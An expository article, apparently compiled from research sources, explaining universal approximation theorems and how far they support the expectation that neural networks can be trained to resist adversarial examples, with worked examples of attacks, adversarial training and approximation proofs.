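# Universal approximation theorems and whether neural networks can be expected to learn robustness to adversarial examples

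## Adversarial examples and the argument from universal approximation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. In the usual illustration, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. A person still sees a panda, but the model classifies the picture as some other animal, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and more than a decade of research has not eliminated it.

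Universal approximation theorems, which predate research on adversarial examples and developed separately from it, show that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) connected the two subjects. The functions that networks can approximate include some that are robust to adversarial examples, so training might be able to find one. The strength of this argument depends on what further assumptions it needs beyond the theorem.

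### Classifiers, perturbations and robust accuracy

A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list x of n pixel values, and computes a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. In a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A neural network adds one or more hidden layers between the input and the scores. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the scores for x fit the correct label y.

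A claim that a classifier is robust has to specify the attacks it covers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, defines them with a perturbation set Δ, which contains the changes δ that an attacker may add to an input x. An attack succeeds if δ is in Δ and the classifier gives x + δ a label other than the true label y. Most commonly, Δ contains every change whose size, in some norm, is at most a small number ε. The maximum norm, ℓ∞, limits the change in each pixel to ε, while the Euclidean norm, ℓ2, limits the overall length of the change. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the benchmark sets ε to 8/255 in the maximum norm, or eight steps of brightness out of 255. Researchers choose ε so that every change in Δ leaves the true label the same.

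Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in Δ. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general), even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still labelled correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. Robust accuracy can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists a conventionally trained network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

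### The linear account

Researchers first speculated that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused adversarial examples, with tiny pockets of error scattered through the input space much as rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

Take a linear score with weight vector w. Adding a perturbation δ to the input gives

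w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

so the score moves by w · δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε, the attacker moves the score furthest by changing every input by exactly ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score then moves by εmn. The limit ε stays the same however many inputs there are, while the movement grows in proportion to n.

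Suppose an image has 10,000 inputs, each weight has magnitude 0.1, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, and together they add 10. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. The attack therefore has a hundred times the effect of random noise that changes each pixel by the same amount, which is why a model can withstand the noise and still fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", because the model responds to whatever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are far stronger.

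Deep networks are not linear, but designers make many of them nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. The account also explains why a perturbation made for one network often works on another: the direction of the change is what matters, and models trained on the same task tend to end up with similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified the same adversarial digits, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time.

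In the main reply, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out that the original score w · x also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio of the perturbation's effect to the score can stay constant. To check this, they enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. The change per pixel needed to make the classifier misclassify 99% of the test digits was about the same at both sizes. They propose that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes tilts until it runs close to the data. The boundary can tilt this way along directions in which the data hardly vary, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

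To see the disagreement in the example above, suppose the pixel values are around 0.5. If all 10,000 weights are positive, the score is about 500, and an attack that moves it by 10 has little effect. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms of the score largely cancel, leaving about 5, and the same attack can easily reverse the decision. High dimension therefore does much less harm when the weights follow a broad pattern in the input, as the weights for 3s and 7s do, than when they are poorly matched to it.

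Proofs support the linear account for networks with random weights, which are the clearest case of a poor match. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study untrained convolutional networks, a type long standard for images. They prove that a single step along the gradient reverses the network's decision with probability at least 0.95, and that for typical inputs the step need only be about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of input values. That is essentially as small as such a perturbation can be. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how their widths change and a smooth nonlinearity, and it does not extend to trained weights.

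Why trained networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples is an open question. Salvatore and colleagues call the linear account foundational, but object that it does not readily explain why attacks that take many small steps beat attacks that take one large step. If the network were really linear near the input, the small steps would have no advantage. They favour the explanation that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class fills nearly every dimension of image space, and so passes close to any given image. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point instead to the way networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. Both papers report that the field has reached no consensus. The argument from universal approximation does not depend on the cause, because it concerns what networks can compute rather than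 why trained networks are fragile.

### From attacks to adversarial training

The linear account led directly to an attack. Near a given input, treat the loss as if it were linear, and the most damaging change within the limit ε is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows, for each input, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. The attacker keeps only the signs and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, and it requires only one gradient calculation. For a linear classifier of two classes, no other attack that changes each input by at most ε raises the loss more. Their classifier of 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under this attack at ε = 0.25.

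A deep network's loss curves, so one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the perturbed input after t steps, α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point in it. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, the attacker uses it to increase the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the procedure from many random points around each image. The end points were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

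The same paper gives adversarial training its standard form, as a problem with one optimization inside another:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over examples x with their labels y. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization finds weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, one attacks each batch of training examples, takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed copies, and repeats with new attacks because each step changes the network. If the inner maximum were exact and the loss small for every example, no permitted perturbation could fool the network on those examples. Real attacks only approximate the maximum, so the guarantee is also approximate.

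Goodfellow and colleagues had used a simpler version in 2014, giving equal weight to the loss on clean examples and the loss on copies perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also explained that adding random noise to the training images is a poor substitute because zero-mean noise has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum, so most noisy copies are hardly more difficult than the originals. In the worked example, random noise moves the sum by 0.1, while the adversarial perturbation moves it by 10.

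### What the 2014 paper argued

Many readers had taken adversarial examples as a mark against deep networks in particular. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this "somewhat misguided", because deep networks, unlike linear models, are "at least able to represent functions that resist adversarial perturbation". A linear score changes at the same rate everywhere. It cannot level off around each training point and also take different values at different training points. A function with flat regions around the data and steep changes between them can do both, and here they invoked the universal approximation theorem of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), which they took to mean that a network with one hidden layer can represent any function to any accuracy if the layer has enough units. (The exact theorem is narrower.)

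The step about linear models is a little too strong as they put it. Robust classification needs a constant label near each point, so the score may vary as long as it does not cross the boundary. A two-class linear classifier therefore keeps its label under any change of up to ε to each input if its score is further from the boundary than ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which is 10 in the example above. Tanay and Griffin constructed a task where this happens. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, and reversing its decision requires turning the right half grey, which would make a person unsure of the class too.

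Linear models do have this limitation on harder tasks, as Mądry and colleagues illustrate with a diagram. A straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through some of the squares drawn around them, which represent the permitted perturbations. Only a more complicated boundary, winding between the squares, keeps each one entirely on the correct side. A linear model cannot represent that boundary with any weights, so no training method can produce it.

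The universal approximation theorem concerns whether a network can represent a function, and Goodfellow and colleagues note in their 2014 paper that it does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find a function with all the desired properties. They also note that standard training does not require resistance to adversarial examples. It lowers the loss only on the unmodified training examples, so a fragile network and a robust one that fit those examples equally well have the same loss. The training procedure therefore has to include the requirement somehow, and they use adversarial training to add it.

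In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that the benefit of adversarial training is clear only for models with enough capacity to become robust, which they thought was clearly the case only where a universal approximation theorem applies. Their closing summary is stronger, stating that linear models lack the capacity and that only structures with a hidden layer should be trained to resist. They applied the same reasoning within a network. Because the final layer alone is a linear model of the last hidden layer, they expected problems from perturbing that hidden layer during training, and they report finding them.

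The paper also gives a reason for doubt. Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near a particular point, had low confidence when adversarial examples fooled them. But when the same researchers tried to build deep versions and other models with enough of this quadratic behaviour to resist attack, all of them fitted their training data badly. The researchers concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb" and hoped for better optimization methods. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) states that, for certain problems, stable and accurate networks provably exist but standard algorithms do not find them. The 2014 argument is therefore a reason to try adversarial training on networks with hidden layers, but it does not predict how well that training will work.

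### Five conditions

An expectation that networks will learn robustness needs a good deal more than the theorem. Five things have to hold, and the sections below take up the evidence in this order:

1. **A network can approximate a robust classifier, if one exists.** The approximation has to be good throughout the perturbation set, since an attacker goes looking for the exceptions.
2. **An accurate and robust classifier exists for the task.** If permitted changes can turn members of two classes into the same input, no function of any kind labels both correctly.
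3. **The network is of feasible size.** "Large enough" could mean larger than anyone can build.
4. **Training finds such a network from the available data.** This takes enough examples as well as an algorithm that reaches the right weights in reasonable time.
5. **The training objective covers the perturbations that matter.** Training against small changes to pixels is no direct reason to expect resistance to rotations or shifts of colour.

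*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives a similar list of possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, enough data is available but the computation is intractable, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. The last three are all ways for training to fail, which suggests how much the fourth condition covers. The list omits network size and the choice of perturbations because the paper considers classifiers in general, with the norm and ε fixed in advance.

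## What the universal approximation theorems prove

Goodfellow and colleagues invoked a two-part theorem from *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989). For a continuous function, some network is close to the function at every point of a bounded region. For a function with jumps, some network is close to the function except on a set of inputs that has small probability. The first part is stronger because it allows no exceptions, so which part applies matters for robustness.

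### One hidden layer and continuous functions

The networks in the theorem compute functions of the form

f(x) = β₁ G(w₁ · x + b₁) + β₂ G(w₂ · x + b₂) + … + β_q G(w_q · x + b_q)

Each term is one hidden unit. The constant b is the unit's bias, and the fixed nonlinear function G is the activation function. The network can have any finite number q of hidden units, and the weights and biases can be any real numbers.

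In the main theorem, G is a squashing function, meaning that it never decreases, approaches 0 as its input goes to −∞, and approaches 1 as its input goes to +∞. The usual example is the logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A squashing function may have jumps, so the threshold function that switches from 0 to 1 at z = 0 is also one.

The first part of the theorem is as follows. Take any squashing function G, any continuous function g of n inputs, any compact set K of inputs and any error η > 0. Then there is a network f of the form above with

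|f(x) − g(x)| < η for every x in K

A set of inputs is compact if it is bounded and contains its own boundary. For example, the set of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1, inclusive, is compact. The approximation is uniform, meaning that the same error limit holds at every point of the compact set K. The theorems don't limit the error outside K.

In mathematical terms, the networks are dense in the continuous functions, much as the fractions are dense in the real numbers. Some fraction lies within any chosen distance of π, but getting closer takes a different fraction, usually with a larger denominator. Similarly, a smaller η generally requires a different and larger network. Hornik and colleagues extend the result to networks with more than one hidden layer and to networks with several outputs, such as classifiers that produce one score per class.

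Several researchers proved versions of the theorem at about the same time. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989), Cybenko proved uniform approximation for continuous activations that go from 0 to 1, even if they decrease in places. Ken-ichi Funahashi proved it the same year for continuous activations that never decrease. The version by Hornik and colleagues also allows activations with jumps.

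### Building a function out of bumps

With a single input the theorem needs no advanced mathematics. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of the online book Neural Networks and Deep Learning, starts from a sigmoid unit with a very large weight. The unit σ(1000x − 400) has a weighted sum of zero at x = 0.4. Below that point its value is almost 0 and above it almost 1, and it climbs from under 1% to over 99% between 0.395 and 0.405. Subtracting a second unit that steps up at 0.6 gives a bump:

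0.8 σ(1000x − 400) − 0.8 σ(1000x − 600)

This is about 0 at x = 0.3, where neither unit is on. At x = 0.5 only the first unit is on, and the value is 0.8. At x = 0.7 both units are on and their contributions cancel, so the value is about 0 again.

One way to approximate a continuous function g on the interval from 0 to 1 is to cut the interval into short pieces and put a bump over each, as high as g is there. Where two bumps meet, one falls as the next rises, so their sum moves from the first height to the second. Because g is continuous, neighbouring heights are nearly equal when the pieces are short enough, so the error is small everywhere, including where the bumps meet.

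Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count the units for a version of this that uses thresholds. Let C be the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. A staircase of C/η threshold units, rounded up, stays within η of g. If C = 2 and η = 0.01, the staircase has 200 units and its steps are 0.005 wide. It equals g at the left end of each step, and g can change by at most 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 over the width of the step. Each unit's output weight is the difference between the heights of two neighbouring steps.

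Many deep networks use the rectified linear unit instead, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and rises in a straight line for positive z. Three of these make a triangular bump:

10 ReLU(x − 0.4) − 20 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 10 ReLU(x − 0.6)

The sum rises from 0 at x = 0.4 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 0.6. After that, the slopes 10, −20 and 10 cancel, so the sum stays at 0. Adding overlapping triangles of this kind can connect chosen points on the graph of g with straight lines.

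Approximation is harder with several inputs because a hidden unit depends on them only through one weighted sum. With two inputs, a bump in the first is a long ridge across the plane. Adding a ridge in the second, also of height h, gives a cross whose centre has height 2h and whose arms have height h. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* removes the arms with a second hidden layer, whose unit switches on only when the total exceeds 3h/2. This leaves a tower over one small square, and many towers of different heights can approximate any continuous function of two inputs. The same construction works for any number of inputs, but it uses two hidden layers, while the theorem needs only one.

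### Two proofs for any number of inputs

Hornik and colleagues prove their result using the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which applies to families of continuous functions on a compact set. The theorem has three conditions: adding, multiplying or rescaling members of the family always gives another member; for any two different points, some member takes different values there; and at every point, some member is not zero. Members of a family that meets all three conditions can uniformly approximate any continuous function on the set as closely as desired.

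One-hidden-layer networks fail the test in one respect, since the product of two networks is not in general a network of the same form. So the proof begins with a richer kind of network that may multiply the outputs of its hidden units. These networks meet every requirement, for any continuous activation that is not constant. The next step is to choose the cosine as the activation, because the identity

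cos a · cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b)

turns every product of cosines back into a sum. Sums of cosines of weighted sums are therefore enough to approximate any continuous function, and the multiplications are gone. What remains is a problem with one input: to imitate a cosine over a bounded interval with squashing units. A staircase does that, much as in the example above.

Cybenko argues by contradiction. Suppose that no network comes close to some continuous function. The Hahn–Banach theorem then supplies a linear rule that assigns a number to each continuous function, gives 0 for every network and does not give 0 for everything. By another standard theorem, any such rule amounts to integrating against a signed measure μ, which spreads positive and negative weight over the inputs. So there would have to be a μ, not zero everywhere, with

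∫ σ(w · x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every w and b

Cybenko calls an activation discriminatory if no such μ exists, and the rest of the proof shows that sigmoids are discriminatory. As its weights grow, a sigmoid unit approaches a step function that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. The positive and negative mass of μ on each side of every plane must therefore cancel. Combinations of these steps can approximate any sine or cosine wave, so the integral of every wave against μ is also zero. Only the zero measure has that property, which contradicts the assumption that μ is nonzero. The proof shows that a suitable network exists but doesn't give a way to construct it.

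### Functions with jumps

An ideal classifier gives one value on cats and another on dogs, so it has to jump somewhere, but networks with continuous activations compute continuous functions. Hornik's *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (1991) gives a simple example. Let g equal 0 on the interval from −1 to 0 and 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, leaving out the point 0. No function that is continuous on the whole interval from −1 to 1 can approximate g everywhere to within a fixed error below 1/2, because it has a single value at 0 and stays close to that value just to the left, where g is 0, and just to the right, where g is 1. Adding units therefore does not help. The theorem on continuous functions does not apply to g because the set of inputs, with 0 removed, is not compact.

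For such functions the second part of the 1989 theorem measures closeness differently. It starts from a probability measure μ, which gives the probability that an input falls in any particular set and so describes how often different inputs occur. The distance between two functions is

ρ(f, g) = the smallest η for which |f(x) − g(x)| > η on a set of probability less than η

Here, the distance between two functions is the greatest lower bound of the numbers η for which the functions differ by more than η on less than a fraction η of inputs, weighted by how often the inputs occur. If the distance is below 0.01, the functions differ by more than 0.01 on less than 1% of inputs, weighted in the same way. The size of the differences on those inputs doesn't affect the distance.

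Hornik and colleagues prove that for every squashing function, every μ and every Borel measurable g, some one-hidden-layer network is as close to g as desired in this sense. Borel sets are those one can build from boxes by taking complements and combining countably many sets at a time. A function is Borel measurable if, for every number c, the inputs where its value is less than c form a Borel set. Practically every function anyone would want to compute is Borel measurable, including functions with jumps, and Hornik and colleagues call the exceptions "pathological".

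In Hornik's example, a single sigmoid, σ(1000x), does well by this standard. Its error exceeds 0.01 only within 0.0046 of the jump, which is 0.46% of the inputs if they are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Raising the weight to a million cuts that share to about 0.0005%, but the error right beside the jump is still almost 1/2.

A corollary in the 1989 paper states that for any measurable function g and any η > 0, there is a compact set K with probability greater than 1 − η and a network that is within η of g at every point of K. This is weaker than the result for continuous functions, where K can be any compact set chosen in advance. When g is only measurable, K has to be constructed in the proof. The construction uses Lusin's theorem, by which a measurable function agrees with some continuous function outside a set of small probability. The network then approximates that continuous function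 uniformly on K.

Cybenko states the same limitation for classifiers. He divides the unit cube into regions, one per class, and proves that some network approximates the labels except on a set of small volume. Points in that set may be misclassified, and he notes that the result "does not guarantee their location". For a single region D that contains its boundary, he shows how to confine the mistakes to a band of width r around D. He replaces the jump at the edge of D with a ramp that is 1 on D and falls steadily to 0 at distance r. Because the ramp is continuous, some network stays within 1/2 of it everywhere. If a point is labeled as inside D when the network's output is at least 1/2, then every point of D and every point at least r away from D gets the right label.

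If no inputs fall in the band, there are no mistakes. In the step example, suppose inputs never come within 0.01 of the jump. The remaining points form a compact set on which g is continuous, and σ(460x) is within 0.01 of g everywhere on that set. A gap between classes can thus turn the weaker kind of approximation into the stronger one, which is why separated classes matter so much for robustness.

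### Fitting a finite set exactly

Hornik and colleagues prove that for any N distinct inputs and any values assigned to them, some network with N hidden units outputs exactly those values. They write out the proof for squashing functions that reach 0 and 1, as the threshold function does, and report that a more tedious argument covers the others.

The construction is another staircase. It uses weights p that give each of the N inputs a different sum p · x, and such weights always exist. The inputs are sorted by that sum, and each hidden unit steps up between one input and the next, with an output weight equal to the difference between their target values. A network with 10,000 hidden units can therefore reproduce any labels for 10,000 images, even random ones.

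Such a network labels every training image correctly, yet its output depends on an image only through one weighted sum of the pixels. Its label for a new image is whatever value the staircase happens to take at that sum. A perfect fit to finitely many examples is therefore easy to achieve and is very little evidence of how the network behaves between them.

### Which activation functions work

Most early papers used the logistic sigmoid, but Hornik showed in 1991 that the result does not depend on its S shape. Any continuous activation that is bounded and not constant allows uniform approximation on compact sets. If the activation is bounded and not constant but may have jumps, networks can still make the average error small, where the average is over any finite measure of how often inputs occur.

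*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) proves that one-hidden-layer networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on every compact set if and only if their activation is not a polynomial. The theorem applies to any activation that is bounded on bounded intervals and continuous apart from a negligible set of points. It therefore covers ReLU, which is unbounded and so falls outside Hornik's theorem as stated.

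Polynomial activations fail because adding hidden units does not raise the degree of the polynomial the network computes. If the activation is z², every hidden unit computes a quadratic function of the inputs, and any sum of quadratics is also a quadratic. Such a network cannot approximate x³ arbitrarily closely on an interval around zero.

The other direction rests on a neat trick. For a smooth activation G and a small number h,

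[G(hx + b) − G(b)] / h ≈ x · G′(b)

The left side is a network with two hidden units, one of which has an input weight of zero, and the right side is a multiple of x. Taking further differences gives x², x³ and so on, provided the corresponding derivatives of G at b are not zero. If G is not a polynomial, there is a b where all of these derivatives are nonzero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, and so every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function on an interval. If the activation is not smooth, the proof first averages shifted copies of it to get a smooth one.

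Leshno and colleagues pass from one input to many by using the fact that sums of functions of the form u(a · x), each depending on a single weighted sum of the inputs, can approximate any continuous function of several inputs. Pinkus, who co-wrote that 1993 paper, calls the solution surprisingly simple after the variety of techniques people had tried, and notes that Laurent Schwartz essentially had the result in 1944 (*Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, 1999).

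The bias is necessary in general. Without it, the activation sin(z) gives only functions that change sign when x does, and no sum of these can approximate cos(x) near zero. Depth is optional, but networks with many narrow hidden layers are also universal. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that the smallest sufficient width is n + 1 for ReLU networks with n inputs and one output.

### Matching slopes as well as values

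Two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different slopes. The function 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. A network that uniformly approximates a function with gentle slopes may therefore have small, steep ripples.

Hornik's 1991 paper also covers the approximation of derivatives. If the activation is bounded, not constant and has m continuous derivatives, then for any function g with m continuous derivatives and any compact set, there is a network that is uniformly close to g on that set and whose partial derivatives up to order m are uniformly close to those of g. Pinkus gives a version that only requires the activation to be m times continuously differentiable and not a polynomial. Neither version covers ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Hornik was interested in applications to signal processing and to robotics, where a controller has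 to learn smooth movements. Derivatives also affect how much a small perturbation can change a network's output.

The result proves that a network with the right slopes exists, but not that every network with the right values also has the right slopes. Ordinary training compares only values, so it may not find a network with the right slopes.

### Size, weights and training

None of these theorems limits the number of hidden units. Hornik and colleagues state that they do not address how many units a given accuracy requires, or how that number grows with the number of inputs. Cybenko suspected "quite strongly" that the overwhelming majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms", because approximation in general becomes so much harder as inputs are added. Pinkus compares networks to polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function on an interval if their degree is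 unlimited but form only a sparse set if it is fixed. Likewise, for a fixed number of hidden units and any reasonable class of target functions, there is generally an error that no choice of weights can get below.

The theorems don't limit the size of the weights either. The bump above used input weights of 1,000, and a sharper edge needs larger ones. The trick with differences uses tiny input weights and huge output weights. With the activation eᶻ and h = 0.001, approximating x takes output weights of 1,000 and −1,000, and approximating x² takes weights in the millions. A small rounding error in the hidden units would ruin the result.

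The theorems also do not provide a training procedure. The staircase construction sets each step using the value of g, which requires knowing g, whereas training has only a finite number of examples. Berzal (2026) goes through the proofs in the technical report *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* and concludes that they do not guarantee efficiency, successful training or good performance on new data.

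### What Hornik and colleagues concluded

The 1989 paper nevertheless concludes that, because networks can approximate any measurable function, any lack of success in applications "must arise from inadequate learning", from too few hidden units or from the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. By this reasoning, an image classifier that adversarial examples can fool would be too small or badly trained, provided that each image has a definite label.

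The reasoning is sound. If a target function exists and the network is large enough, good weights exist too, so if such a network performs badly, its weights must be wrong. But "inadequate learning" then covers every way training can fail, from too few examples to the wrong objective. These failures have different remedies, and some may have none. White's separate work on statistical learning, which the paper cites, addresses part of this problem.

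The conclusion also depends on what counts as success. For functions with jumps, the theorem guarantees only a small distance ρ, and a network can meet that guarantee while being badly wrong on inputs that rarely occur. If those inputs matter, the network could count as a failure even though it was large enough, the target was deterministic and learning had reached the accuracy the theorem guarantees.

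Universal approximation cannot by itself explain why neural networks succeed where other methods do not, because polynomials can also approximate every continuous function on a compact set, and so can lookup tables with fine enough cells. The theorems of Hornik and colleagues therefore do not imply their further claim that the successes of neural networks up to then were "not just flukes" but a reflection of their universal approximation capabilities.

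### Levelt's objection

An early warning against reading too much into the theorem came from the study of language. In 1989 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman cited the theorem and wrote that multilayer networks "are effectively Turing machines". A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it can carry out any procedure that can be spelled out step by step. Levelt (1990), in *Are multilayer feedforward networks effectively Turing Machines?*, replied that the theorem does not show that multilayer networks are equivalent to Turing machines.

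Levelt considers a toy language with the four words "John", "Peter", "went" and "and". He lists every string of these words, shortest first, and numbers them. The function g is 1 for the number of a grammatical string and 0 for any other. The first grammatical string is the seventh, "John went". The list is infinite, but the theorem requires a measure with a finite total, so Levelt gives the first string a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, for a total of 1.

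Suppose we want a network within 0.01 of g. The first seven strings carry all but 1/128 (about 0.008) of the weight. A network with seven hidden units can get those seven exactly right, which is close enough by the theorem's standard, even if the network is wrong about "Peter went" and every string after it. In Levelt's words, "the network fools us" by being correct on a finite set of strings that we are supposed to value highly. Grammar is interesting because its rules apply to sentences of any length, and the approximation leaves this out. Giving every string equal weight would fix the problem, but the total weight would then be infinite and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem on continuous functions does not help either, because an endless list of numbers does not fit in a compact set.

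Part of this objection applies only to language. Images of a fixed size with bounded pixel values form a compact set, so they have no counterpart to the endless list. The point about weights also applies to images, because an attacker may choose inputs that almost never occur naturally.

Levelt also separated what a network can represent from what it can learn. Work in automata theory, which studies simple abstract machines, had found surprising mismatches between the two, and he saw no reason to expect networks to be different. The dispute continues in much the same terms. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) responds to the argument that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, so a large enough network can represent it. The paper grants that representational capacity is not the limiting factor, but objects that the theorem does not guarantee that training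 on finite data will find the right parameters.

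## From approximating a function to resisting perturbations

If a robust classifier exists, the universal approximation theorems show that some neural networks are close to it. Whether those networks are also robust depends on the kind of closeness the theorem guarantees.

### Rare errors that are always nearby

Cybenko showed that a network can approximate a classifier, whose output jumps between classes, with a misclassified set as small as desired, but he could not control where that set lies. A network can therefore have almost perfect accuracy and no robustness. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and all belong to the same class. A network labels them correctly except in 100 narrow spikes, each 0.00001 wide, centred at 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on. The spikes take up 100 × 0.00001 = 0.1% of the interval, so the network is 99.9% accurate. But every point lies within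 0.005 of a spike, so an attacker who may move the input by 0.005 can always reach a mistake, and robust accuracy is 0%.

Two steep sigmoid units can make each spike, so the network needs only about 200 hidden units. The example also works for images if the spikes depend on the brightness of a single pixel. The attacker then changes that pixel by at most 0.005, which is less than a sixth of the 8/255 that the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark allows for every pixel.

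A better approximation of the same kind doesn't improve robustness. Making the spikes a tenth as wide raises accuracy to 99.99%, but robust accuracy stays at 0% if their spacing stays the same. The example shows only that the theorem does not rule out such spikes. It is not evidence that training produces them.

Closeness in measure also may not depend on the perturbed inputs at all. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the second is always 0. The score x₁ − 100x₂ is right on every input that occurs, yet changing the second coordinate from 0 to 0.02 turns a score of 1 into −1. Inputs with a nonzero second coordinate have probability zero under the data distribution, so they don't affect the distance ρ, and the distance between this score and the robust score x₁ is zero.

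One could choose a probability measure that covers the perturbed inputs, for example by adding random noise to the data. The theorem would then guarantee that errors can be made rare among random perturbations, but an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random.

In *Distributionally Robust Approximation Property of Neural Networks*, Ceylan and Prömel (2025) prove the stronger result that a single network can have a small average error under every distribution in a family, even when the target function has jumps. The family has to be compact in a particular sense, which implies that no distribution in it puts much probability on sets that are very small under a single reference measure. In the spike example, take the uniform distribution as the reference and allow any distribution that makes no region more than ten times as likely. The network's error rate can then rise from 0.1% to at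 most 1%. An attacker who moves every input into a spike makes the spikes a thousand times as likely, which puts the attack outside this family.

If a shift in the data multiplies the probability of any set of inputs by at most a fixed factor, a sufficiently accurate network will still have a small average error. An attacker who can choose the exact input is not limited in this way. Ceylan and Prömel consider the family of all distributions that put all their probability on one point between 0 and 1. A common reference measure would have to give positive weight to each of uncountably many points, which no finite measure can do. A small error under every distribution in this family requires a small error at every point, which a continuous network cannot achieve for a function with a jump. The theorem therefore helps with shifts in the data distribution but does not cover adversarial perturbations.

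### When the classes are separated

Uniform approximation rules out the spikes, because a spike tall enough to change the label would exceed the error limit. To get robustness from uniform approximation, we need to approximate a continuous function that stays well away from zero on both classes.

Let A and B be two classes whose members are always at least 2r apart, and let d(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest point of A. Define

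h(x) = ½ [ d(x, B) − d(x, A) ]

On A, the distance to A is zero and the distance to B is at least 2r, so h is at least r. On B, h is at most −r. The function h is also 1-Lipschitz, because moving x by some amount changes its distance to either class, and therefore h, by no more than that amount.

Now take a network f that is within η of h throughout a compact region that includes the perturbed inputs. For any x in A and any perturbation δ,

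f(x + δ) ≥ h(x + δ) − η ≥ r − ‖δ‖ − η

The right side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than r − η, so the network labels every such perturbed input correctly. The same argument works for B with the signs reversed.

With r = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the network resists every perturbation smaller than 0.08. If an attacker moves a member of A by 0.07, for example, h can fall from 0.1 to 0.03 and the network's output can be another 0.02 lower, so the output is still at least 0.01. A more accurate network brings the guaranteed radius closer to 0.1. No classifier can guarantee a radius larger than r if two members of opposite classes are exactly 2r apart, because the point halfway between them is at distance r from both.

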